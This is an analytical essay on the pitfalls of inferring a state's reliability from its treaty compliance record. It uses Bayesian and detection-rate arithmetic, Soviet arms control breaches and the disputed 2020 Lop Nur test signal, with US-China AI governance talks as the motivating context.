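# Pitfalls in judging a state's reliability from its record of keeping treaties

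## What a compliance record is and how people argue from it

A state's compliance record is the known history of its commitments and of whether it kept them. Governments, and the analysts and campaigners who advise them, consult such records when deciding whether to sign an agreement with a state they do not trust. They reason much as lenders do, that a borrower who repaid the last three loans will probably repay the next. But states have no equivalent of a credit bureau to compile their records. Their promises differ greatly in what they demand, some violations are never discovered, and many of the people who write the history already have a view on whether to sign.

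The matter now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because the United States and China are discussing limits on it. Before a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US officials said they wanted to see whether the two governments should set up a channel on AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). By September, AI governance was likely to come up again at a planned meeting in Washington, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

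In July 2026 two American organisations published opposite readings of what to expect from Beijing. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argue that China favours arms control on AI because "Beijing intends to cheat". In their view, Americans would obey the rules because American law backs treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. Their precedents are Germany under the Versailles Treaty and Soviet nuclear arms control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, presents Chinese statements going back to 2017 as signs of a willingness to coordinate. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a position between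 the two, welcoming talks but opposing any signed agreement. It criticises Beijing for sending diplomats instead of engineers to the talks that the Biden administration opened in 2023, and adds that the Trump administration seems to be doing the same. German and Soviet conduct, Chinese statements and the make-up of a delegation are all evidence, but none of them shows whether China kept a promise that it had a reason to break.

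### Commitments, breaches and exits

A binding commitment is a promise in a treaty or other instrument that creates a legal duty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its title, and requires the parties to perform it in good faith. A political commitment is a public promise by a state that creates no legal duty. One example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which contained human rights provisions for Eastern Europe but by its own terms has no legal force. Such promises can still matter. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, count human rights instruments, including the Final Act, as a catalyst of the revolutions of the 1980s in Eastern Europe and Latin America.

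Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, starts from the political scientist Oran Young's definition: a state complies when its actual behaviour conforms to the behaviour prescribed, and fails to comply when its behaviour departs from that "significantly". A breach is doing what a commitment forbids or failing to do what it requires. The word "significantly" leaves room for argument, which is probably unavoidable. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to American highways, where the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the speed limit and the police seldom object.

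Exit is lawful withdrawal from a commitment, not a breach of it. Many arms control treaties contain a clause for it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, allowed either side to leave on short notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. R Street Institute describes two historical cases that show why the distinction matters. Japan withdrew in 1934 from the naval treaty system that had capped its battleships, and then built without regard to those limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, stayed in, and secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programmes in history. R Street Institute treats both as defection, which is reasonable from the viewpoint of a navy that has planned around the old limits. But Japan's case is very different evidence about whether a state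 keeps its commitments while it still professes them, because Japan's partners knew it had left.

A state's reliability is how likely it is to keep a commitment when it would gain from breaking it. That condition matters because nearly every state keeps nearly every promise it has no wish to break, so its conduct under those promises is very weak evidence of what it would do when tempted.

### Complying without changing anything

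Simmons separates compliance from two things that people often confuse with it. Implementation means passing domestic rules meant to bring about compliance. Effectiveness is whether the agreement helps with the problem it was meant to address. A badly designed agreement can have perfect compliance and no effect on that problem. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the International Whaling Convention, whose members kept fully to the quotas its commission set. The whale population still crashed, because the quotas were too high.

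A state can also comply with a treaty without changing its behaviour. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A country with no nuclear weapons and no plans for any could join it, carry on as before, and keep a spotless record.

From 1954 the shipping nations limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage. Compliance was disappointing for more than two decades because it was hard to measure what a ship released in mid-ocean, and tighter limits brought only modest gains. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization instead required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which physically keep oil out of the discharged water. Chayes and Chayes put compliance with that standard at close to 100%, although it was expensive for tanker operators, and discharges from the new ships fell to almost nothing. Compliance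 improved because the rule changed, not because shipowners suddenly became more law-abiding, so a compliance rate partly reflects how the rule is written.

### From commitment to comparison

Compiling "China's record" or "America's record" takes several steps, and errors can enter at each one.

1. A state chooses its commitments, and it may choose mainly those that cost it little.
2. It keeps or breaks them, and a breach that comes from muddle or poverty can look from outside like one that comes from intent.
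3. Someone detects the breach, or fails to, or raises a false alarm, which is a recorded breach that did not happen.
4. Someone publishes the finding, and a government may sit on what it knows or publicise a weak charge because that suits its policy.
5. Someone quotes the published case, and an advocate can pick the cases that fit the conclusion.
6. Someone compares the result with another state's record, even though the two states may have made different promises under different degrees of scrutiny.

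The ABM Treaty required each side to place its early-warning radars along the edge of its territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border, pointing northeast across Siberia. Moscow maintained for years that the station tracked objects in space and so fell outside the rule, then admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate it. From the Reagan administration onward, American presidents sent Congress reports alleging a long series of Soviet violations. Chayes and Chayes judge that every charge except Krasnoyarsk was contestable, meaning that a detached observer could not readily have called it a breach. The Soviet record therefore looks worse if one counts all the charges than if one counts only the clear breaches. A contestable charge could still be true, and the Soviet Union did have a germ weapons programme. A fair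 comparison of the two countries would also have to include the opaque shelters that the United States put over its missile silos during modification work in the 1970s, after promising in the SALT I arms agreement not to use deliberate concealment.

### How much one kept promise shows

Suppose that all six steps have gone well and the record is accurate. How far should it move anyone's opinion? Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how beliefs should respond to evidence, gives the answer in a compact form:

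new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds here are for the state being reliable. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 4 to 1 mean 80%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the state is reliable, divided by its probability if the state is not.

Suppose a reliable state keeps a burdensome promise 90% of the time and an unreliable one keeps it 50% of the time. One kept promise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so an observer who began at even odds should move to 1.8 to 1, or about 64%. A broken promise has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which takes the same observer from 50% down to about 17%. A breach weighs more than a kept promise in this example, and three kept promises and one breach leave the odds roughly where they started (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2 is about 1.17). These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for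 China or any other state, and sorting states into two types is a simplification.

If reliable and unreliable states would keep a promise equally often, the ratio is 1 and a kept promise is no evidence of reliability. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the tests are separate. Five costly promises, independently kept, would raise the odds almost nineteenfold, but five articles about one kept promise describe a single test and raise the odds only by a factor of 1.8.

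The odds a person starts with also matter. A sceptic who starts at 1 to 4 and an optimist who starts at 4 to 1 can look at the same kept promise, agree on its ratio of 1.8, and correctly reach 31% and 88%. A good part of the disagreement over China may be of this kind, with people citing the record when they disagree mainly because of their views about the Chinese political system.

### How often states keep their word

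Most scholarly discussion begins with a remark by the international lawyer Louis Henkin, who wrote that "almost all nations" observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Chayes and Chayes point out that people constantly repeat this claim but that nobody, so far as they know, has supplied evidence for it, and they doubt that anyone could. They give the example of Iraq, which respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait. Counting borders would give it a meaningless score of three out of five. Simmons describes the same difficulty as a missing denominator, since calculating a rate of breach requires knowing the total number of obligations or opportunities to breach. Rates are easier to establish for rulings by courts and trade panels, but she warns that these are a biased sample, because governments that submit to a ruling are likely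 to be those already willing to give way.

Realists, who explain international politics by power and interest, hold the rival view that states keep their bargains only while doing so serves them. Chayes and Chayes consider that claim just as untestable as Henkin's. The two camps mostly agree about the facts. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, conceded that states had in most instances observed international law scrupulously, and put this down to shared interests and the balance of power. If both theories predict a great deal of compliance, observing it cannot show which of them is right.

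Chayes and Chayes take as a working assumption that states tend to comply with treaties, and they give three reasons. Reassessing at every turn whether compliance is worthwhile takes time and effort, so officials follow the rule they already have. Treaties come out of long bargaining within and between governments, and no state has to join one that goes against its interests. Officials, like other people, also tend to feel that they ought to obey the law. But if states mostly sign treaties that suit them, their later compliance is weak evidence of reliability. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made roughly this reply in 1996.

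When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes think the usual explanation is something other than a decision to cheat. They name three causes.

- Unclear treaties. The world trade rules of the time forbade import quotas, so the Nixon administration had Japanese steel producers limit their own sales to the United States "voluntarily". Whether that broke the rules is a question that Chayes and Chayes ask and leave open.
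- Limited capacity. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully met the duty to report their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries, which for the most part could not do so without technical help.
- Time and changed circumstances. Treaties often demand changes that take years, while conditions shift in the meantime, so a snapshot at any one moment can mislead.

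They accept that some governments signed human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of carrying them out. But they believe wilful breach is infrequent, and they offer little evidence for this. They appeal to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and to a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty theoretically interesting cases in two centuries of American history in which there was a serious question whether to comply with an inconvenient commitment. The survey covers only one country, and it counts cases where compliance was in question, whether or not a breach followed.

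Their list of causes is useful even to someone who rejects their optimism, because the cause of a breach affects its likelihood ratio. A late ozone report from a ministry without chemists is about as probable from a reliable state as from an unreliable one, so it should hardly change the odds that the state is reliable, while a secret weapons laboratory should change them a great deal. Dodge and Hochberg's charge against Beijing is of the graver sort because it concerns intent. They base it on the difference between a state whose law enforces treaties and one whose ruling party stands above the law. Chayes and Chayes grant part of this, writing that in Western countries the principle that government is subject to law adds to the pressure to comply. But they add in a footnote that it is not clear that democracies are more law-abiding, and cite a 1972 American appeals court ruling that Congress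 may denounce treaties if it sees fit and that the other branches can do nothing about it.

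## Which breaches are detected and reported

A secret weapons laboratory counts against a state only if somebody discovers it. The gap between a state's conduct and its compliance record varies by field, country and decade, so one state can look better than another merely because its breaches are harder to detect.

### The arithmetic of detection

The true breach rate, v, is the share of its obligations that a state really breaks. The detection rate, d, is the share of real breaches that someone discovers. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of kept obligations that someone wrongly records as broken. Together they produce the recorded breach rate, r:

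r = v·d + (1 − v)·f

The first term covers the real breaches that observers caught, and the second covers innocent conduct that they mistook for a breach. Rearranging gives r − f = v·(d − f), and so

v = (r − f) / (d − f)

The record supplies only the reported rate of breaches, r. Treating r as the true rate assumes that observers detect every breach (d = 1) and never report one that didn't happen (f = 0).

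Suppose a state has 100 obligations in each of two fields, and there are no false alarms. In an open field, the state commits 10 breaches and observers discover 80% of them, so the record contains 8. In a closed field, it commits 30 and observers discover 10%, so the record contains 3. The state has fewer than half as many recorded breaches in the closed field, even though it commits three times as many there.

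False alarms distort the record most where detection is poor. If observers also mistake 2% of kept obligations for breaches, they add 1.8 false entries to the 8 real ones in the open field and 1.4 to the 3 real ones in the closed field. Nearly a third of the closed field's recorded breaches are then false. If f equals d, the formula fails and the record is worthless as evidence, because observers are as likely to accuse an innocent state as a guilty one.

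Such errors occur in arms control. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 on the charge that it was hiding banned weapons, and inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles. Smaller cases come up often. When two tremors struck northern Iran in late 2024, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, announced that they were earthquakes. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the head of CTBTO has had to reject persistent claims on social media that they were secret nuclear tests.

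The detection rate also determines how much comfort to take from finding nothing. Say a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its partner is cheating, and its inspectors come back with a clean report. Leave false alarms aside, so that an honest partner always passes. If the inspectors catch only 20% of cheats, a cheat passes 80% of the time, and the probability of cheating becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26%.

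A clean report from inspectors who catch only 20% of cheats hardly changes the probability that a state is cheating. If they catch 90%, a clean report lowers that probability to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%. In general, a clean report favours honesty by a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − d), where d is the share of cheats caught. The ratio is 1.25 for the weaker inspection and 10 for the stronger one.

About ten clean reports from inspectors with a 20% chance of detecting a breach are as informative as one from inspectors with a 90% chance, provided that the ten inspections are independent. Often they aren't. For example, if inspectors may visit only the buildings that the host has declared, the tenth visit is as likely as the first to miss a laboratory somewhere else.

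### Who finds the breaches

Breaches are detected much better in some fields than in others. To explain why, the political scientist Xinyuan Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, asks whether the people injured by a breach can tell that it has happened and who did it, and whether their own government wants to protect them.

Breaches of trade agreements are usually detected and reported, because an exporter shut out of a foreign market notices the loss at once, knows whom to blame, and complains to its own government. That government can take the case to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which therefore spends almost nothing on detection. But Dai notes that grievances greatly outnumber formal complaints, because a firm first considers whether a case is worth the money, and its government then decides whether helping the firm is worth the trouble. Governments also tend to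 represent producers more than consumers, so a breach that hurts only consumers may never become a WTO case.

Victims of human rights abuses know what has happened to them, but the culprit is their own government, and those who speak out may suffer more abuse. Information gets out, if at all, through campaigning organisations. States' own reports are a poor substitute. Dai cites a 1992 United Nations survey in which virtually all of the 164 states that belonged to a major human rights treaty were behind on at least one report. Governments report much more reliably to the International Labour Organization, submitting over 80% of the reports due in almost every year. Dai links this to the seats that workers and employers hold on its conference committee, where they can contradict their governments. Abuses in Mexico escaped international scrutiny for a long time, until groups inside and outside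 the country began to document them. Dai does not say so, but it follows that a government that crushes such groups will tend to improve its apparent record.

Weapons violations are even harder to detect. A hidden arsenal injures nobody until someone uses it, so no victim notices it, and the people who work on it are under orders to keep quiet. States that fear one another have good reason to pay for monitoring, and under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty they gave the job to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Dai describes the agency as inspecting every safeguarded facility twice a year, but those inspections don't cover undeclared facilities. South Africa, then outside the treaty, kept about twenty years of nuclear work, including finished bombs, largely out of public view.

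The harm that environmental agreements address is often invisible or hard to trace, and governments that want to stop a neighbour's pollution may also want to protect their own factories, so they spend little on monitoring. Only 13 of 57 parties to seven environmental treaties filed any report in 1990, according to an American audit that Dai cites. Campaign groups do some of the monitoring instead. Greenpeace, for instance, caught Russia dumping hundreds of tons of low-level nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan. But these groups choose their targets, often for political effect, and Dai regards their monitoring as perhaps the least systematic kind.

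Dai's article sets out to explain who monitors what, and it contains no estimates of d. It does suggest why a long list of trade disputes and a short list of proven arms control breaches do not show that a state is more honest about warheads than about steel. Exporters have lawyers to pursue trade breaches, but a secret laboratory is guarded, which makes breaches there harder to detect. China's 2015 pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking is closer to the arms control case, because a company may never notice the theft or may be unable to prove who did it.

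### Two Soviet breaches

The Soviet Union broke two arms control treaties in the same years, and outsiders were much better at detecting its violations of one than of the other.

The radar near Krasnoyarsk was a huge building in open country, so a satellite photograph could show that its position and the direction it faced broke the ABM Treaty. American satellites detected it in the summer of 1983, while it was still under construction. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that it was almost certainly a violation, and in October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to his own parliament that it was. Its existence was never in dispute, so the argument during those six years was about its purpose.

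The Soviet germ weapons programme broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the day the treaty took effect in March 1975. The treaty had no inspectors, and from above, fermenters for anthrax look like fermenters for vaccines. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The United States raised the matter publicly in March 1980. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and several respected American scientists found this plausible as late as 1988. The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In 1994 a team under the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the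 meat story credible, showed that the victims had lived and worked along a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

The Soviet germ weapons programme violated treaty obligations for about seventeen years before Moscow admitted it. An accident and a defector exposed the programme, with no help from treaty monitors. Someone compiling the Soviet record in 1988 would have listed a radar that never went into operation as a clear breach, but the germ weapons programme only as a suspected one. States try harder to hide the breaches that would disgrace them most, so those missing from a record may well be more serious than those on it.

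### The alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

China's record includes an unresolved case. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and it cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by the German foreign policy institute SWP, signatories still have a duty under the Vienna Convention not to undermine the treaty's purpose. China has also joined the other recognised nuclear powers in a moratorium on testing, which is a political commitment.

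On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. American officials had previously voiced "concerns" in their annual compliance report, but *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) describes this as their first direct accusation. DiNanno said China had hidden the blast by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

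Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence eleven days later. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a seismic signal of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. The station is about 450 miles from Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). Ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, even the weakest of those tests moved the ground about 140 times as much as this signal did.

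Yeaw later called the signal "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said it did not look like mining, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

#### What the monitoring network recorded

Commentators have read the CTBTO's two statements in opposite ways. On the day of DiNanno's speech, CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the date in question, and that later analysis had not changed this. It added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. On 17 February, CTBTO (2026) said that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 9:18, far below the 500-ton level, and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone.

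Batool, in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, treats the first statement as a public rejection of the American claim, which goes too far because the network could easily have missed a test of that size. SWP describes the two events as explosions with an epicentre beneath the test site. But the CTBTO never called them explosions, and the coordinates it published don't match that location well. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, places them well over 100 kilometres from the site. They are also roughly 60 kilometres apart, whereas SWP's suggestion that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the blast would require both signals to come from the same spot. The positions of such faint events are very uncertain, so the distance between them doesn't refute the suggestion, but it hardly supports it.

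NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, independently analyzed the signal. It found strong compressional waves relative to shear waves, a pattern that explosions tend to produce. Small earthquakes can produce it too, particularly when only one good station has recorded the event. Liang quotes NORSAR as concluding that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation".

#### How big an explosion?

If the signal did come from an explosion, the estimate of its yield depends almost entirely on whether a cavity muffled it. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons of TNT, and SWP reports that the US State Department estimated about 10 tons. Both estimates assume no muffling. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, cited by Liang, a cavity in hard rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, and a cavity in salt by a factor of up to 70. With a hard-rock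 cavity, an apparent yield of 10 tons would therefore mean an actual yield of 200 to 400 tons. A long tunnel muffles less well than a spherical cavity, and chemical explosions in such tunnels have shown factors of only 5 to 10.

SWP reasons that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear device, since the explosions the treaty permits in weapons research are smaller. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the large figure assumes that someone muffled the blast, and the main reason to assume so is the suspicion that it was a secret nuclear test. Without that assumption, the evidence fits an explosion of about 10 tons, which conventional explosives could produce, or no explosion at all.

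Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the very large site, or in those tunnels without marking the surface, so the images neither support nor refute the allegation. They also raise two problems that better sensors would not solve. First, the treaty contains no agreed definition of a nuclear test, and the United States reads it as banning any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Second, a safety experiment can go wrong, as in 1957, when an American one unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons. Proof of a nuclear explosion would therefore not show that China had meant to cause one.

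#### Later work and the Chinese denial

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 for events in a region about 750 kilometres across. The method, waveform cross-correlation, detects faint signals with the same shape as stronger ones from the same area, and can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. The search found 30 events, only one of which was in the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin. Twelve of them occurred on 22 June. Kitov thinks most came from open-pit mines and other industry, based on the time of day. The one event in the bulletin occurred 80 minutes after the alleged test, and Kitov considers it too strong to have been the test. Kitov worked from the date alone and does not connect any of the 30 events with the 9:18 signal. An analyst still needs to check the software's detections.

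Even so, the exercise shows how common small background events are. If the region produces around ten a day, someone who searches years of recordings will eventually find one that resembles an explosion. The signal would be much better evidence if other intelligence had first pointed American analysts to that date. Washington has not said publicly whether that happened.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for resuming American tests, and its ambassador in Geneva said that China had never violated the treaty. These denials are very weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would also deny the charge, as Moscow did over the radar and over Sverdlovsk. The United States may also have had a motive for making the accusation. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others,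 and a Chinese test would help to justify that.

China's refusal of closer scrutiny is slightly stronger evidence. Yeaw said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the ones the United States allows near its own test site, and SWP reports that China and Russia declined a Biden administration invitation to send observers to Nevada. An innocent state could accept such offers more easily. But a nuclear power with a smaller arsenal has other things to hide, so an innocent China would probably be almost as likely to refuse as a guilty one.

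The case should go into China's record as a probability. Recording it as a breach would treat a faint signal, mainly from one station, as proof of a nuclear explosion. Recording it as compliance would be an equally large mistake, because a network that detects explosions above 500 tons cannot rule out a smaller or muffled one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thought a secret test on that day 10% likely before hearing of the signal, and judges the signal three times as probable with a test as without one. That analyst should move to 25%, and a colleague who began at 50% should move to 75%. SWP, writing in August 2026, called the evidence inconclusive but still advised the German government to take the possibility of a violation seriously.

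### Breaches that governments keep quiet

Whoever discovers a breach may not make it public. If p is the chance that they do, the formula becomes r = v·d·p + (1 − v)·f. If 50% of 30 real breaches are detected and 40% of those are disclosed, the public learns of 6.

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that rivals often have reason not to publish the breaches they find. Many states keep a rule partly because they believe that others are keeping it, and news of a breach damages that belief. It also makes the violator look more threatening to its neighbours, who may respond by breaking the rule themselves. A government that wants the rule to survive may therefore do better to hide what it knows and press the violator in private. Carnegie and Carson drew their evidence from declassified records of how American officials handled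 intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes. In a 2019 article they added the more familiar motive that publishing the proof can reveal how spies obtained it.

The theory is hard to test fully because the best-kept secrets are missing from the archives too, but the germ weapons case fits it. After Pasechnik's defection, the British and American governments took their evidence to Mikhail Gorbachev privately in the spring of 1990. They said almost nothing in public, partly because they did not want to weaken a Soviet leader with whom they were ending the Cold War. For a time, the public record therefore contained less evidence of the gravest Soviet breach than British and American government files did.

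Policy also had a good deal to do with the timing of the Lop Nur accusation. The event took place in June 2020, but the American government did not describe it publicly until February 2026, just after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. SWP considers this no coincidence. Weitz observes that by releasing selected intelligence, Washington also advertised how much it can detect. By September the American and Chinese governments had been quietly discussing the suspected tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). A researcher who counted accusations by year would find a sudden deterioration in China's conduct in 2026, when only Washington's choice of what to announce had changed.

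### When the monitors become stricter

Detection rates also change over time, which can hide changes in how well a state complies. Suppose a state cuts its breaches from 20 to 10 per 100 obligations over some decades, while observers improve their detection rate from 40% to 80%. The record shows 8 breaches per 100 obligations in both periods, and critics conclude that the state has not improved.

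Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that something like this has happened with torture, political killing and similar abuses. The standard measures are scores that researchers give each country after reading the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. By those scores, the world had made no progress in 35 years. Fariss proposed that Amnesty and the State Department now look harder for abuse, look in more places, and count more kinds of conduct as abuse. The first two changes raise d. The third broadens the definition of a breach, so a country can get a worse score for behaving exactly as before.

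To separate changes in conduct from changes in how strictly it is judged, Fariss built a statistical model covering 1949 to 2010. It treats each country's true respect for human rights in each year as a hidden quantity that the datasets reflect imperfectly. Some datasets are scores based on annual reports. Others record particular events, such as mass killings, and researchers compile and revise these after the fact from many sources. Fariss let the strictness of the scores vary from year to year but held that of the event data constant. This model fitted the data better than one with fixed standards, and its estimates showed respect for human rights improving. They also linked ratification of the UN Convention against Torture with better conduct, reversing a well-known earlier finding that linked it with worse conduct.

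The result depends heavily on the assumption that the event data are consistent over time. In 2018 David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replaced all the scores for lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and the model produced the same upward trend, so mass killings had evidently been driving it. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every kind of abuse could count similarly, the improvement disappeared. It seems fair to conclude that mass killing by governments has become rarer and that the question of torture is still unsettled. The mechanism Fariss describes is plausible whichever side is right about the trend, and it works against any state whose record now gets much closer attention than in 1990.

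### Estimating what the record misses

We can try to correct for this by estimating d and f and putting them into the formula, but the result depends heavily on those estimates. The table shows the true rate calculated under different assumptions for a record with 3 breaches per 100 obligations.

| Detection rate | True breach rate if f = 0 | If f = 1% | If f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
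| 10% | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 30% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| 80% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

The same three breaches are compatible with a state that breaks one promise in a hundred and with one that breaks most of them. Any published estimate from such a record should therefore be a range, not a single figure. If observers believe that d lies between 5% and 30% and that false alarms are negligible, the true rate lies between 10% and 60%. This range is wide, but it lets readers see that the uncertainty comes from the monitoring.

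Sometimes d can be measured. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the experiment imitated the kind of muffled test that China is alleged to be conducting. Because the experimenters know exactly what they set off and when, they can check which instruments detect it. But results from one kind of rock may not apply to another. The CTBTO network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, which is evidence that it can detect large explosions but not that it can detect one of 10 tons.

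Another method estimates the number of undetected breaches by comparing the lists of two observers who work separately. Suppose one finds 12 breaches, the other finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The first observer caught 4 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 40%. If 12 breaches are 40% of the total, the total is 30. The two lists together contain 18, so 12 breaches have escaped both observers. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used a more elaborate form of this method in 2003 to count deaths in the country's internal war. Witnesses had reported about 24,000 deaths to the commission, which estimated a total of some 69,000. A reanalysis by Silvio Rendón in 2019 put the figure at about 48,000, which suggests how much the modelling choices matter even with thousands of cases. Arms control offers only a handful of cases, and the observers are seldom independent.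 If both rely on the same satellite or the same defector, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate of the total will be too low.

Historical estimates of the detection rate d are too high by an unknown amount. Researchers can use old archives to list the breaches that eventually came out and calculate what share observers caught at the time, but that list omits breaches that never came out. A government that intends to cheat will also choose the method with the lowest detection rate it can find, so an average over past breaches overstates the chance of detecting the next one. If d is unknown and false alarms are rare, the recorded breach rate gives a minimum for the true rate, which could be anything from there up to 100%. If false alarms may be common, the recorded rate doesn't give a minimum either.

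Governments, unlike historians, can raise the chance that future breaches are detected. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing for reciprocal visits to American and Chinese nuclear sites. Visits to Lop Nur would not settle what happened there in June 2020, more than six years earlier. They would make a report of no breaches in later years stronger evidence, but only for the tunnels that the visitors were allowed to enter.

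## Promises that are easy to keep

A compliance record could mislead even if observers detected and reported every breach, because states choose which promises to make. A government that expects to break a treaty can decline to sign it, or bargain until the terms fit what it already plans to do. This creates a form of selection bias, because the promises in its record are not a fair sample of the promises that other states might want from it.

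In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) built their reply to Chayes and Chayes on this point. They agree that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment is rare. But they reject the inference that punishment hardly matters and that much stricter treaties would work just as well without it.

They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music programmes do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. She can't judge the effect of the cuts from her count without allowing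 for the difficulty of the pieces.

A treaty's depth is how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. If a treaty limits each member to 100 missiles, its depth is 50 missiles for a state that planned to build 150, and zero for a state that planned to build 80. The same treaty can therefore be a hard test of one member's reliability without testing another's.

### Twenty easy promises and one hard one

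Bayes' rule shows how little easy promises reveal. Suppose that a reliable state keeps an easy promise 99% of the time and an unreliable one keeps it 97% of the time. The likelihood ratio of one kept promise is 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02. Twenty kept promises, if they are independent tests, multiply the odds that the state is reliable by

(0.99 / 0.97)²⁰ ≈ 1.5

An observer who began at 50% would move to 60%. The single burdensome promise in the earlier example had a ratio of 1.8 and moved the same observer to 64%. It would take 29 easy promises to match that. In practice it would take more, because a state often keeps its easy promises for the same reason, such as having no interest in the forbidden activity, and those promises are then not independent evidence.

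Breaking an easy promise is much stronger evidence than keeping one. With the same figures, a reliable state breaks such a promise 1% of the time and an unreliable one 3%. The ratio is 1/3, so a breach lowers the observer's confidence that the state is reliable from 50% to 25%. One breach outweighs all twenty kept promises. These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever nearly every state would keep the promise.

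### Why deeper promises are harder to keep

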